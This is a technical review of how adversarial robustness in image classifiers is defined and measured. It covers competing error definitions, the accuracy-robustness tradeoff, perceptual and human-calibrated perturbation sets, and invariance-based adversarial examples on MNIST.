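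So a long learned list looks robust under the first two definitions even if the true list is short. This happened in the experiments with FIND-S, a textbook learning algorithm that starts with all the bits on its list, here 100, and removes any bit that is 0 in a training example whose true answer is 1. If the true list has 20 bits, only about one random input in a million has the answer 1. The 7,232 training examples almost never included one, so the algorithm kept all 100 bits.

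The learned rule then answers 0 to almost every input, with an average error below 0.01%. Changing its answer takes about 50 flips, because about half of its 100 bits are 0 and all of those must become 1. Making it wrong takes only about 10 flips. Changing the zeros among the true list's 20 bits to ones makes the true answer 1, but the learned rule still answers 0 because of zeros among its other 80 bits. Prediction-change and corrupted-instance robustness therefore overstate, by a factor of about five, the number of flips needed to cause an error.

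A different algorithm never produced lists longer than the true ones. For that algorithm, the three measures were almost equal for true lists of 20 bits or more. So the size of the disagreement depends on the kind of error the classifier makes, and it is large for classifiers that fail to change their answer when they should.

Diochnos and colleagues conclude that error-region risk should be the default, and Gourdeau and colleagues also prefer it. But it requires a classifier to be right about inputs unlike any in the data, as an example from Gourdeau and colleagues shows. Suppose the first two bits are equal in every input that occurs, and the correct label is either always the first bit or always the second. A learner can't tell which rule is true from any amount of data. Ordinary error is the same either way, but flipping one of the two bits makes them unequal, so the two rules then give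 different labels. Whatever classifier the learner chooses, its error-region risk is at least 50% if one of the two rules is the true one.

### Accuracy against robustness

In Bunzel's comparison, robust ImageNet models were on average 8.5 points less accurate on unaltered pictures than ordinary models of similar design. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that robustness and accuracy are inherently in tension. At least some of the theoretical conflict comes from measuring error as corrupted-instance risk.

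In an extreme example, Zhang and colleagues divide the line from 0 to 1 into stripes of width ε, with true labels that alternate between 0 and 1. Every input lies within ε of a stripe with the other label, so the true rule has a corrupted-instance risk of 100% even though its ordinary error is 0%. A classifier that always answers 1 is wrong about half the inputs, and its corrupted-instance risk is 50%, the lowest that any classifier can achieve. Minimising this risk would therefore favour the constant classifier over the true rule. Error-region risk is 0% for the true rule and 100% for the constant classifier, because every input is in or within ε of a stripe labelled 0, where the constant classifier is wrong.

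Suggala and colleagues argue that an unavoidable conflict between accuracy and robustness would be strange, because people recognise pictures both accurately and robustly. They blame the definition and prove that their own removes the conflict if the oracle is a *Bayes optimal classifier*, which gives each input its most probable label and so has the lowest possible ordinary error. Under that condition, any classifier that minimises ordinary error plus a multiple of their adversarial risk also has the lowest possible ordinary error.

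They also show that the usual definition creates no conflict if some Bayes optimal classifier keeps its label throughout the ball around practically every input. This *margin condition* is truth proximity with the Bayes optimal classifier as the oracle. If no Bayes optimal classifier meets it, giving enough weight to corrupted-instance risk makes the best solution less accurate. In a test with simulated data, the inputs filled two squares with a gap of 2 between them, and 30% of the inputs in each square had the less common label. Training for robustness left ordinary error at its minimum of 30% for ε up to 1, half the gap, but could raise it for larger ε.

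How much of the 8.5-point gap this explains depends on how many photographs have a neighbour in the ball that people would label differently. Suggala and colleagues did not determine that number for the radii in common use. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite evidence that the classes in many practical tasks are well separated, and for such data a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. If classes of photographs are well separated too, the definition explains little of the gap.

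One possible explanation is a shortage of data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied linear classifiers on well-separated classes. With n training examples and d input values, a standard method's ordinary error falls in proportion to 1/n. But for every learning method, some data of this kind make its robust error at least proportional to d/n. Images have thousands of input values, so the gap between the two errors could be large, though the proof does not cover deep networks. If the classes are further apart than the radius requires, the number of input values no longer matters.

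An accurate classifier can still have a high robustness error under every definition above. Suggala and colleagues describe a linear classifier with the right weights on the features that matter and a tiny weight on each of many irrelevant features. Its ordinary error is within 2 points of the minimum, but small changes to the irrelevant features, which leave the true label unchanged, can make it wrong on at least 95% of inputs.

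### Redefining robustness

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, work with probabilities instead of single labels. Let p(x) be the true label probabilities for an input x, q(x) the model's probabilities, and KL a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The usual robust error and their replacement, SCORE (for "self-consistent robust error"), are

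usual: average over x of [ max over x′ of KL( p(x) ‖ q(x′) ) ]

SCORE: average over x of [ max over x′ of KL( p(x′) ‖ q(x′) ) ]

SCORE differs from the usual measure only in comparing the model with the truth at x′, as error-region risk does. A model that reproduces the true probabilities everywhere has a SCORE of zero, but it is generally not the best model by the usual measure, which Pang and colleagues call a paradox. They trained a small network on 60,000 simulated examples with each measure. The network came close to the true probabilities under SCORE but settled on different ones under the usual measure.

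For a real perturbed picture, nobody knows p(x′). Pang and colleagues get around this by replacing KL with a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The distance from p(x′) to q(x′) is then at most the distance from p(x′) to p(x) plus the distance from p(x) to q(x′). If R is the usual robust error measured with this distance, it follows that

|R − C| ≤ SCORE ≤ R + C

where C is the average, over inputs, of the largest change in the true probabilities within the ball. C does not depend on the model. Lowering R therefore lowers the upper limit on SCORE, but once R drops below C, lowering it further raises the lower limit. In a simulation with C at about 0.12, SCORE began to rise at roughly that point. A model can thus be trained to resist change too much.

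For real pictures C is unknown, so the practical advice is to keep the original picture's label and use squared error instead of KL. Pang and colleagues reported top-ranked results on RobustBench at the time with this change. But RobustBench measures corrupted-instance risk, so those results do not directly show that SCORE itself improved.

Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, instead let the radius vary with the input. They point out that a fixed radius that is even slightly too large can make the most robust classifier disagree with the most accurate one on half of all inputs, as in the striped example. Their *adaptive robust loss* counts a failure at x if the classifier mislabels x or changes its label closer to x than the Bayes optimal classifier does. On the line from −1 to 1, a classifier must keep its label for a distance of 0.5 around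 x = 0.5 but only 0.03 around x = 0.03, so the true rule has a loss of zero.

Applied exactly, this loss is very strict. The threshold at 0.05 is 0.05 too close to every input it labels 1, so it fails on all inputs above 0 and scores 50%, no better than the constant classifier. Chowdhury and Urner propose a less strict version for actual datasets, which sets the radius around each example to a fraction of the distance to the nearest example with a different label. If the fraction is one half and the examples are densely packed, the threshold fails only on inputs between 0 and 0.1. The true rule then scores 0%, the threshold 5% and the constant classifier 50%, which is a sensible order.

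This version needs only the dataset's labels. If the fraction is at most one half, balls around examples with different labels cannot overlap, so the requirements never conflict. But people might still label a picture inside one of these balls differently from the example at its center, especially where examples are sparse and the balls are large. The published paper, *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2022), makes the same case for a locally adaptive measure. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) has a similar aim and defines the most robust classifier among those with the best possible accuracy.

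### Why benchmarks keep the corrupted-instance form

Corrupted-instance risk remains the standard because it is easy to measure. Gourdeau and colleagues point out that checking it at x requires only the classifier and the correct label of x, which the test set contains. Prediction-change risk doesn't even require the label, but a benchmark based on it would rank a constant classifier first, because such a classifier never changes its prediction.

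Error-region and pairwise risk both depend on g(x′), and nobody can collect those labels in advance because an attack makes new pictures for each classifier. Testing 100 models on 5,000 pictures would require people to label 500,000 altered pictures, even with only one per original for each model. A full search would require many more labels, since someone would have to check at each step whether the correct label had changed. At 100 steps per picture, a single model would require 500,000 judgements.

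A compromise that needs less human labeling is to run the usual attack and have people check only the pictures that fooled the classifier. Discarding those that people relabel would remove some false errors, but it could also hide real ones, because the same ball may contain another picture that fools the classifier and keeps its human label. The check would also miss cases where the classifier should have changed its label but did not, because the attack looks only for perturbations that move the classifier away from the stored label.

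## Which changes count as small

All these error rates are calculated for a perturbation set chosen beforehand. A good set would contain only pictures that people label the same as the original. It would include ordinary variations, such as the same scene a moment later or in slightly brighter light, but not every picture of the class. Researchers use norm balls mainly because they are easy to compute with. But they exclude many changes that people ignore, and a large enough ball also includes changes that alter people's labels.

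### The size of a one-pixel shift

Suppose a picture of 224 by 224 pixels is black (0) on the left half and white (1) on the right. Moving it one pixel to the right and filling the gap with black changes only one column, from white to black. That column has 224 pixels with three values each, so 672 values change by 1, and the l2 distance is √672, or about 25.9. Few people would notice the difference, but the distance is about 13 times the l2 radius of 2 that Wang and colleagues used for ImageNet.

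More edges make the distance larger. If the picture is made of vertical black and white stripes, each w pixels wide, a one-pixel shift changes one column per stripe, and the l2 distance is 388/√w. With stripes one pixel wide, every value flips and the distance is 388, the same as between an all-black picture and an all-white one, and the largest possible for pictures of this size.

| Change to a 224 × 224 picture | l2 size | l-infinity size |
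|---|---|---|
| One black-white edge moves by one pixel | 25.9 | 1 |
| Stripes eight pixels wide move by one pixel | 137 | 1 |
| Stripes one pixel wide move by one pixel | 388 | 1 |
| Every value rises by 0.1 | 38.8 | 0.1 |
| Every value moves up or down by 4/255 | 6.1 | 0.016 |
| *Radius of a typical ImageNet test* | *2* | *0.016* |

Real photographs have softer edges and less contrast, so their distances are smaller. But moving even a single edge between two similar greys, 0.4 and 0.6, by one pixel gives an l2 distance of 5.2. Rotating the picture by one degree has a similar effect because it moves the outer parts by about two pixels. Raising every value by 0.1 looks like a slightly longer exposure, but it is more than six times the usual l-infinity radius. High robust accuracy within these balls therefore does not guarantee that a classifier can handle a slight camera movement or change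 in lighting.

### Changes that replace the object

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) use two ImageNet photographs to show that a change can be small by the l2 norm and still alter the human label. A change of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, and a change of 22 replaces a hermit crab with a strawberry. They also show each original with random noise of the same l2 size, which they call imperceptible. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, noise of size 19 spread evenly would change each value by about 12 of the 255 levels, so it might be visible as faint grain, but people would still see a goldfinch. Both replacements are smaller, by the l2 norm, than a one-pixel shift of a single sharp edge.

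These pictures show that the l2 norm ranks changes badly, but 19 is almost ten times the usual radius, so they don't show that the balls in current tests contain pineapples. If repainting a square n pixels wide changes each value by 0.5, the change has an l2 size of about 0.87n. A radius of 19 therefore allows a square 22 pixels wide, about 1% of the picture, while a radius of 2 allows a square only about two pixels wide. Tramèr and colleagues argue that the problem must arise in any collection with small objects, because a small l2 change can cover them up. However, a change within a radius of 2 could cover up only a tiny object.

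In one cited example for the l-infinity norm, a change of up to 16/255 to each pixel value made a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is also an ImageNet class. A random change of the same size has no such effect. But 16/255 is four times the usual ImageNet radius, and people might well still answer "cat". On ImageNet, then, the clearer fault of the balls in current use is that they exclude too many small changes.

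### Distances that match human labels

One might hope to solve both problems with a better distance. Tramèr and colleagues define what a perfect one would have to do. A distance is *aligned* with the oracle g if, for every picture x,

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂) whenever g(x₁) = g(x) and g(x₂) ≠ g(x)

The rule is that every picture with the same label as x must be closer to x than every picture with a different label. A distance that breaks this rule even once is *misaligned*. The l2 norm breaks it for the goldfinch photograph. Brightening the photograph by 0.1 moves it by up to 38.8 and it still shows a goldfinch, while a change of only 19 turns it into a picture of a pineapple.

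Misalignment means no single radius is right. Let ε\*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives x a different class. For the goldfinch, ε\*(x) is at most 19. A classifier trained with a radius below ε\*(x) may still mislabel the brightened copy, which lies outside the ball. With a radius of 39, the ball includes the brightened copy, but this also trains the classifier to label the pineapple a goldfinch.

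"Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations" states in Lemma 4 that constructing an aligned distance, one that always places an input closer to members of its own class than to members of any other, is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. Anyone who had such a distance and one labeled example from each class could classify every input correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example.

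1. Store one correctly labelled picture of each class.
2. Measure the distance from a new picture to each stored picture.
3. Return the label of the closest one.

Under an aligned distance, a new picture of a goldfinch is always closer to the stored goldfinch than to any other stored picture, so the rule never makes a mistake, even with only one example per class. Conversely, any perfect classifier can be used to define an aligned distance, which is 0 between two pictures with the same label and 1 otherwise. This distance is useless for measuring the size of a change, because all photographs of goldfinches are at distance 0 from one another.

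The lemma does not rule out using a norm to test robustness, because a test needs much less than alignment. If x is a photograph of a goldfinch, alignment requires a photograph of a different goldfinch, in flight and seen from behind, to be closer to x than a copy of x with the bird painted over. A test needs only a region around x in which the human label stays the same, and a small enough norm ball is usually such a region.

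The lemma also does not cover distances that are only approximately right, although its proof extends to some of them. Suppose a distance gets each comparison wrong with probability at most δ. With C stored pictures, the rule fails only if at least one of C − 1 comparisons fails, so its error rate is at most (C − 1)δ. For ten classes and a δ of 1%, that is at most 9%. A distance that is nearly aligned over all pictures would therefore yield a good classifier with little extra work, so finding one should be about as hard as building that classifier. But a distance could be accurate for pictures close to x and poor elsewhere, and the lemma does not limit how much such a distance could improve on l2.

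### Learned perceptual distances

One way to build a better distance is to take it from a trained network, since networks already classify pictures fairly well. LPIPS ("learned perceptual image patch similarity") passes both pictures through such a network and compares the activations of its internal layers instead of the pixel values. Its developers fitted the weights in this comparison to people's judgements of which pictures look alike.

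In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues replace the norm with LPIPS. Their attack looks for a picture that fools the classifier within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original, and their training method uses these pictures as ordinary adversarial training uses those made by PGD. They conclude that the LPIPS ball closely approximates the set of all imperceptible changes that fool a model. They also report that their defence works against kinds of attack not used in training.

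Even a set containing exactly the imperceptible changes would leave out visible ones that preserve the label, such as the cropping of the boxing match. LPIPS is also computed by a neural network, whose activations can change greatly when pixels change slightly. An attack that maximises the classifier's loss within an LPIPS ball will tend to find pictures for which LPIPS is a poor guide to what people see. The same concern applies to the training method of Addepalli and colleagues, which also relies on a computed perceptual difference.

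Later tests showed that training against a perceptual distance does not make a model robust to every distortion that people tolerate. RLAT is a CIFAR-10 model produced by a faster, approximate form of training with LPIPS. When Hu and colleagues tested how well it recognised cars under such distortions, its accuracy fell from 99.4% to 91.3% under contrast changes, while an ordinary network's fell only from 99.5% to 98.1%. RLAT also lost more accuracy than the ordinary network under brightness changes and frost, but less under JPEG compression.

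### Common corruptions

Another approach lists the changes one by one instead of using distances. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich did this in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). Their test set, ImageNet-C, applies 15 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths, to the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. The corruptions include noise, blur, frost, brightness and JPEG compression.

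The ImageNet-C score is an average over these pictures rather than a worst case, so a classifier can score well and still have a robust accuracy of zero in a norm ball. But the pictures include many everyday changes far outside any norm ball in use. Hendrycks and Dietterich chose the five strengths by hand, so it is unclear whether people can still recognise the object at the strongest setting, or whether they could still recognise it at much higher strengths.

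### Neighbouring video frames

Video is a source of small changes that occur naturally. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, picked one random "anchor" frame from each of several thousand videos and took up to ten frames on either side of it, about 0.3 seconds each way. Frames this close can still look quite different if the camera or the object moves fast, so four trained reviewers compared each neighbouring frame with its anchor.

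The reviewers checked that both frames showed the labelled object. They marked a pair as dissimilar if it had significant motion or a significant change in background or blur, or if only one frame showed a distinctive feature, such as a dog's face. They then went over all doubtful pairs together and counted a pair as similar only if a strict majority agreed. About 81% of the 71,660 pairs passed. They form two collections, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, with 3,139 anchor frames in total. YTBB-Robust draws on YouTube videos.

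A classifier counts as correct on an anchor frame only if it labels every frame in the similar set correctly. This is the corrupted-instance definition with the similar set replacing the norm ball. The table gives results for ImageNet-Vid-Robust.

| Network and training | Accuracy on anchor frames | Accuracy on worst similar frame | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 67.5% | 52.5% | 15.0 |
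| ResNet-50, with JPEG-compressed copies added | 68.8% | 53.2% | 15.6 |
| ResNeXt-101, l-infinity adversarial training | 54.3% | 40.8% | 13.5 |
| ResNet-50, further training on video frames | 80.8% | 65.7% | 15.1 |
| ResNet-152, further training on video frames | 84.8% | 70.2% | 14.6 |

For at least 15% of the anchors, the standard ResNet-50 therefore labelled the anchor correctly and a similar frame incorrectly. These are robustness errors that arose without an attacker. Across the 45 classifiers that Shankar and colleagues tested, the median drop in accuracy was 16 percentage points on this collection and 10 on YTBB-Robust. More accurate networks also did better on the worst frame, but they were still less accurate on it than on the anchor.

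Dissimilar frames account for little of the drop. Without the human review that removed them, the ResNet-152 would have lost 16.2 points instead of about 14.5. Scoring each set by its worst frame matters more. An earlier study by Keren Gu and colleagues scored frames one at a time, so it found that the best classifiers lost only about 3% of their accuracy on frames up to 0.3 seconds away. A network that misclassifies one frame in twenty loses little by that measure, but it fails the whole set if a single error is enough. The worst case is more relevant for a car that decides whether to brake from each frame, while the average is adequate for a program that takes a vote over a second of video.

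Resistance to norm-ball attacks helped only a little. The adversarially trained network was about 3 points more accurate on the worst frame than other networks with similar accuracy on the anchors, but many ordinary networks were more accurate on both. These figures describe only networks from 2019 or earlier. The method is also limited because 20 frames sample only the changes that occurred in one video.

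### People and networks under distortion

Tests with video rely on reviewers to remove large changes. Another method is to make a change gradually stronger and measure the strength at which people begin to misclassify the image. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Robert Geirhos and colleagues had people and three networks (GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152) sort distorted photographs into 16 everyday categories. They used twelve types of distortion, including reduced contrast, rotation, blurring filters and uniform noise, at a range of strengths, and collected about 83,000 human answers.

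People were more accurate than the networks under nearly all the distortions. Networks trained on one type of distortion beat people on that type but did very poorly on others. Training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did not make a network resistant to uniform noise, although the two look much alike to people. A classifier can therefore look robust if it is tested on the same distortions it was trained on.

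The three networks are now old, but researchers still use the human answers. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) analyses those answers alongside the three networks and versions of ResNet-50 trained on one distortion or on mixtures of several.

### From human tolerance to a requirement

Hu and colleagues adapted this experiment to find the range of each distortion that people tolerate, and used that range to build a test for classifiers. Their procedure has five steps.

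1. *Choose the distortions.* They started with 50 distortions from two software collections and a checklist of hazards for computer vision. Of the 50, 45 matched a hazard on the list and 31 of those could vary continuously. They kept one distortion per hazard, which left eight.
2. *Put them on one scale.* A brightness setting that ruins a bright photograph may improve a dark one, so the setting itself is a poor measure. They used a formula called visual information fidelity (VIF), which estimates how much of the original's visual information survives in the copy. The *visual change* is 1 − VIF, or 0 if the change is invisible or improves the picture.
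3. *Collect human answers.* For each distortion they made 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures and obtained five answers per picture to the question of whether it showed a car, which gave 80,000 answers for the ImageNet photographs.
4. *Find the limit.* They grouped the pairs by visual change, smoothed the results and looked for the point at which people's accuracy became significantly lower than on the originals. They found a second limit in the same way for agreement between the answers to the original and the altered picture.
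5. *Test the classifier.* They generated new altered pictures within the limits and checked whether the classifier's accuracy, or the share of labels it kept, was lower than the baseline.

The limits on the scale of visual change, where 1 means that all visual information is gone, were as follows.

| Distortion | ImageNet: accuracy | ImageNet: agreement | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: agreement |
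|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Red, green and blue shift | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |

People could still recognise a car when, by this formula, blur had removed nearly all the visual information, but colour jitter began to impair their recognition at about half. The formula therefore doesn't measure how difficult a distortion is for people, so the experiment has to set a separate limit for each one. The limits also depend on the pictures. For JPEG compression, the limit is 0.94 on ImageNet but 0.60 on the tiny pictures of CIFAR-10, so a tester cannot reuse one collection's limit for another.

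None of the 13 classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but the test is stricter with classifiers than with people. The human range extends until a drop in accuracy is statistically detectable, so undetected drops don't count against people. A classifier passes only if its estimated drop plus 1.645 standard deviations is zero or less, so one whose accuracy did not drop at all would usually fail.

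ResNet50's accuracy on ImageNet pictures fell only from 99.5% to 99.1% under Gaussian noise, on an easy task with two possible answers. Some classifiers kept slightly more of their labels over the whole range of changes than under the faintest ones. The largest drops in accuracy were on CIFAR-10, where RLAT lost 8 points under contrast changes.

The human limits also depend on the design of the experiment. With more participants, it could have detected a smaller drop, which would have narrowed the tolerated range. People might have coped with stronger distortions if they had looked for more than a fifth of a second.

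### Comparing people and networks over the whole range

A follow-up, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, replaced the question about cars with the 16 categories from the 2018 experiment. It tested 14 distortions on 7,718 participants, who gave about 70,000 answers on distorted pictures and 50,000 on originals. The researchers plotted accuracy against visual change instead of looking for a cut-off. Visual change ran from 0 to 1, so the area under the curve is the average accuracy over that range.

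The score comparing a network with people is 1 minus the share of the area under the human curve that lies above the network's curve. A network that is at least as accurate as people at every point on the curve scores 1. For median blur, an ordinary ResNet-50 had an average accuracy of 0.53 and a score of 0.64, which implies an average accuracy of about 0.84 for people. After further training on about 12,000 pictures, its accuracy rose to 0.69 and its score to 0.83. As in the 2018 experiment, training on a distortion helps with that distortion, so this gain does not show that the network would handle a new one better.

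None of the 21 networks matched human accuracy over the full range. Under Gaussian noise, the best three networks, one of them adversarially trained, were more accurate than people once visual change exceeded 0.85, where people could make out very little. Over the entire range, these three also kept their labels more consistently than people did.

All the networks were more consistent than people when the change was tiny. This probably reflects the measure, which again compares answers from different people. Two people may disagree about an unchanged picture, while a network always gives it the same label.

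The same study shows that ImageNet-C unevenly samples the changes that people can handle. The researchers divided the scale of visual change into 40 equal parts and counted how many contained at least 20 pictures. ImageNet-C covered 59% of the scale for brightness, 56% for Gaussian blur and only 33% for motion blur. For Gaussian noise, it had almost no pictures with a visual change below 0.5. Uneven sampling can affect rankings. Two versions of the NoisyMix network scored almost the same on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, but one was better over the whole range. Hu and colleagues found that ImageNet-C stops short of the human limit for Gaussian noise, defocus blur and frost. It goes beyond the limit for brightness, so a classifier's score is lowered by errors on some brightened pictures that people struggle with too.

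People's curves for four kinds of noise were statistically indistinguishable, as were their curves for five kinds of blur. A tester could therefore measure human tolerance for one kind of noise and reuse the result for the others. Networks need a separate test for each kind, because most tolerated uniform noise better than Gaussian noise.

Neither experiment measured human tolerance for shifts or rotations. VIF applies only to changes in pixel values such as noise, blur and colour, and the researchers note that geometric changes would need a different measure.

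## When people change their label and the model does not

A classifier can fail by changing its label when people keep theirs. It can also fail in the opposite way, by keeping its label when a small change has turned the picture into something else. Suppose that a classifier labels x correctly. A changed picture x′ is an *invariance-based adversarial example* for x, as Tramèr and colleagues define it, when all of the following hold:

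- x′ lies in S(x);
- f(x′) = f(x);
- g(x′) ≠ g(x), and g(x′) is a class rather than "no class".

The table sets this failure beside the robustness error. It assumes that the model is right about x.

| | Model keeps its label | Model changes its label |
|---|---|---|
| **People keep their label** | Correct | Robustness error |
| **People change their label** | Invariance-based adversarial example | Correct if the model's new label matches the human one |

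If a change turns an image of a cat into one of a dog, a good classifier should switch its label to "dog". A model that switches to "frog" is still wrong. A standard robustness test compares the model's answer for the changed image x′ with the stored label of the original image x. This scores the model correctly when people would keep their label, but when they would change it from "cat" to "dog", the test marks "cat" as correct and "dog" as an error.

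### How the idea developed

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term and demonstrated the failure with a network that, unlike an ordinary classifier, discards no information about a picture until the last step. It turns the picture's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers, uses 1,000 of them as scores for the ImageNet classes and ignores the rest. Because every step before the last is reversible, the researchers could combine the class scores of one picture with the ignored numbers of another, then run the network backwards to get a new picture.

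The new picture looked like the one that supplied the ignored numbers, but the network gave it exactly the same class scores as the other picture. The network was about as accurate as the standard ResNet-18, with an error of 29.5% on ImageNet photographs compared with 30.4%. A gradient search produced nearly the same effect on an ordinary ResNet-152. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this to the usual training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the training labels but not for using all the evidence that bears on the class.

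Their definition did not limit the size of the change, which makes the failure too easy to find if only the final label matters. If a classifier mistakes one handwritten 3 for an 8, that unaltered 3 counts as an invariance-based example for every 8 the classifier gets right. Tramèr and colleagues therefore required x′ to lie in a norm ball around x.

A geometric example shows why the two failures need separate tests. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) took points from two spheres in 500 dimensions, with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. Their classifier decides which sphere a point is on from its distance to the centre, but it ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates. It is almost always right on random points.

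An attacker can take a point on the outer sphere and move some of its length into the ignored coordinates. The point stays on the outer sphere, but the classifier computes a shorter distance and labels it "inner". The attacker can also start with a point on the inner sphere and increase the ignored coordinates until the point reaches the outer sphere, and the classifier still labels it "inner". Attacks that try to change the label while staying on the same sphere fail on inner points, and invariance attacks fail on outer points.

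### Why a constant label must fail

If people label some picture in the ball around x differently from x, a classifier that gives every picture in the ball the same label must get at least one of them wrong.

Let r be a classifier's true robust accuracy, and let h be the share of test pictures whose ball contains a picture that people put in another class. A classifier that always agrees with people must change its label somewhere in each of those balls, so its robust accuracy is at most 1 − h. A classifier with robust accuracy r makes an invariance-based error near at least r + h − 1 of the test pictures, because at least that share have a ball in which the classifier's label stays constant but people's label changes. This matters little if h is 1%, but if h is large, a high robust accuracy is evidence against the classifier.

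Reshaping the ball to follow human classes would remove the conflict, but a distance that did this perfectly would already solve the classification task.

### Turning one digit into another

Tramèr and colleagues measured the effect on MNIST, a standard dataset of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. They chose it because it was the only dataset on which researchers had achieved high robust accuracy at large radii. Their attack does not use the classifier. For the l0 norm, which counts changed pixels, it works as follows.

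1. Take a test picture, say an 8, and all the training pictures of other digits.
2. Rotate each of these by up to 20 degrees, shift it by up to 6 pixels, slant it by up to 20% and resize it by up to 50%. Pick the version that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels, perhaps a 3.
3. Mark the pixels where the two differ by more than 0.5 and group them into clusters.
4. Apply different combinations of clusters to the 8, and use a network that models how digits look to choose a convincing result.

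Selecting clusters roughly halves the number of changed pixels, to an average of 26 out of 784 for the successful pictures. The simpler l-infinity version picks a target digit that suits the original (a 1 becomes a 7 or a 4), aligns it, and blends the original towards it without changing any pixel by more than 0.3 or 0.4.

The researchers generated 100 pictures for each setting, and one of them also altered 50 test pictures by hand in a pixel editor. Forty people then labelled 100 pictures each, half of them unaltered. The researchers counted an attack as successful if at least 70% of people agreed on a new label. Everyone gave the same answer for 98 out of 100 originals.

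The last three columns of the table cover only pictures whose human label changed, and show how often each network gave the new label. Binary-ABS is a model designed to be robust, and the PGD network was adversarially trained at a radius of 0.3.

| Change | Human label changed | Ordinary network agrees | Binary-ABS agrees | PGD network agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l0, about 26 pixels | 55% | 80% | 47% | 56% |
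| l-infinity, 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| l-infinity, 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 8% | 16% |
| l-infinity, 0.3, by hand | 26% | – | – | – |
| l-infinity, 0.4, by hand | 88% | – | – | – |

Some of the success rates look a little high. For the l0 attack, Tramèr and colleagues report 55 pictures with a new label, 34 with the old one and 18 without agreement, which adds up to 107 although there were only 100 pictures. Jacobsen and colleagues' 2019 account of what appears to be the same experiment gives 48, 34 and 18. It also gives a lower figure for the l-infinity attack at 0.3, with only 14 pictures relabelled. The higher figures may include pictures whose most common label changed but was chosen by fewer than 70% of people.

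The comparison with the ordinary network is also less reliable than it looks in the table. In the 2019 account, an undefended network agreed with people on 54% of the relabelled l0 pictures and on none of the l-infinity ones, so it did no better than some robust models. The table's row for 0.3 is based on about 21 pictures.

Better evidence comes from a series of networks trained at different radii. The larger the radius, the less often the network's labels matched people's on the relabelled digits. The unwanted invariance extended to changes larger than the training radius, although the robustness did not. The network trained at 0.2 had a robust accuracy of only 6% at 0.3, yet on digits relabelled after changes of 0.3 or more, its labels matched people's less often than an undefended network's did.

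### What a certificate guarantees

Tramèr and colleagues also tested an MNIST network that other researchers had proved to have a robust accuracy of at least 87% at a radius of 0.4. This means that for at least 87% of the test pictures, the network still gives the stored label after any change that moves no pixel value by more than 0.4. Attacks alone could not establish this, and nobody found a mistake in the proof.

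The proof does not show that the stored label is correct for all those pictures. The network returned the original label for 96 of the 100 automated examples at 0.4, but agreed with people on 63% of them (the paper's introduction gives 60%). It agreed with people on 12% of the 50 hand-made examples. A network that never changed its label would get almost the same results, since people did not adopt a new label for 63% of the automated pictures and 12% of the hand-made ones.

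When the certificate covers a picture, one relabelled neighbour shows that the network makes a mistake, without anyone having to run the network. With r at 87% and h at 88%, the network makes an invariance-based error near at least 75% of the test pictures, though this figure is rough because the 88% comes from only 50 pictures. A classifier that always agreed with people would have a robust accuracy of at most about 12%.

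A network can ignore changes that turn one digit into another and still do well on test data. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to MNIST being too tidy. Its digits are centred and straightened, so features that mean little in general predict the class well within the collection. For instance, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, and small changes hardly affect it.

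A toy problem shows how a model can keep its label when the true class changes. The true class is the sign of one feature, which is either −0.5 or 0.5. A second feature is either −1 or 1 and almost always has the same sign as the first in the collected data. A classifier that uses only the second feature is accurate on this data, and its label stays the same under changes of up to 0.99, but any change above 0.5 can reverse the true class.

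### Are the MNIST radii too large?

A radius of 0.4 is 102 of the 255 levels, about 13 times the usual radius for CIFAR-10. It allows black to rise to 0.4 and white to fall to 0.6, which leaves a faint grey digit on a slightly different grey. At a radius of 0.5, any image can be turned into the same uniform grey. Even 0.4 allows such large changes that it's unsurprising that someone with a pixel editor can change the digit.

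Researchers could use large perturbation radii on MNIST because nearly all its pixels are close to black or white. A classifier that first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 is unaffected by most changes below 0.5. But Jacobsen and colleagues show that a picture people read as a 4 can become identical to a 1 after rounding.

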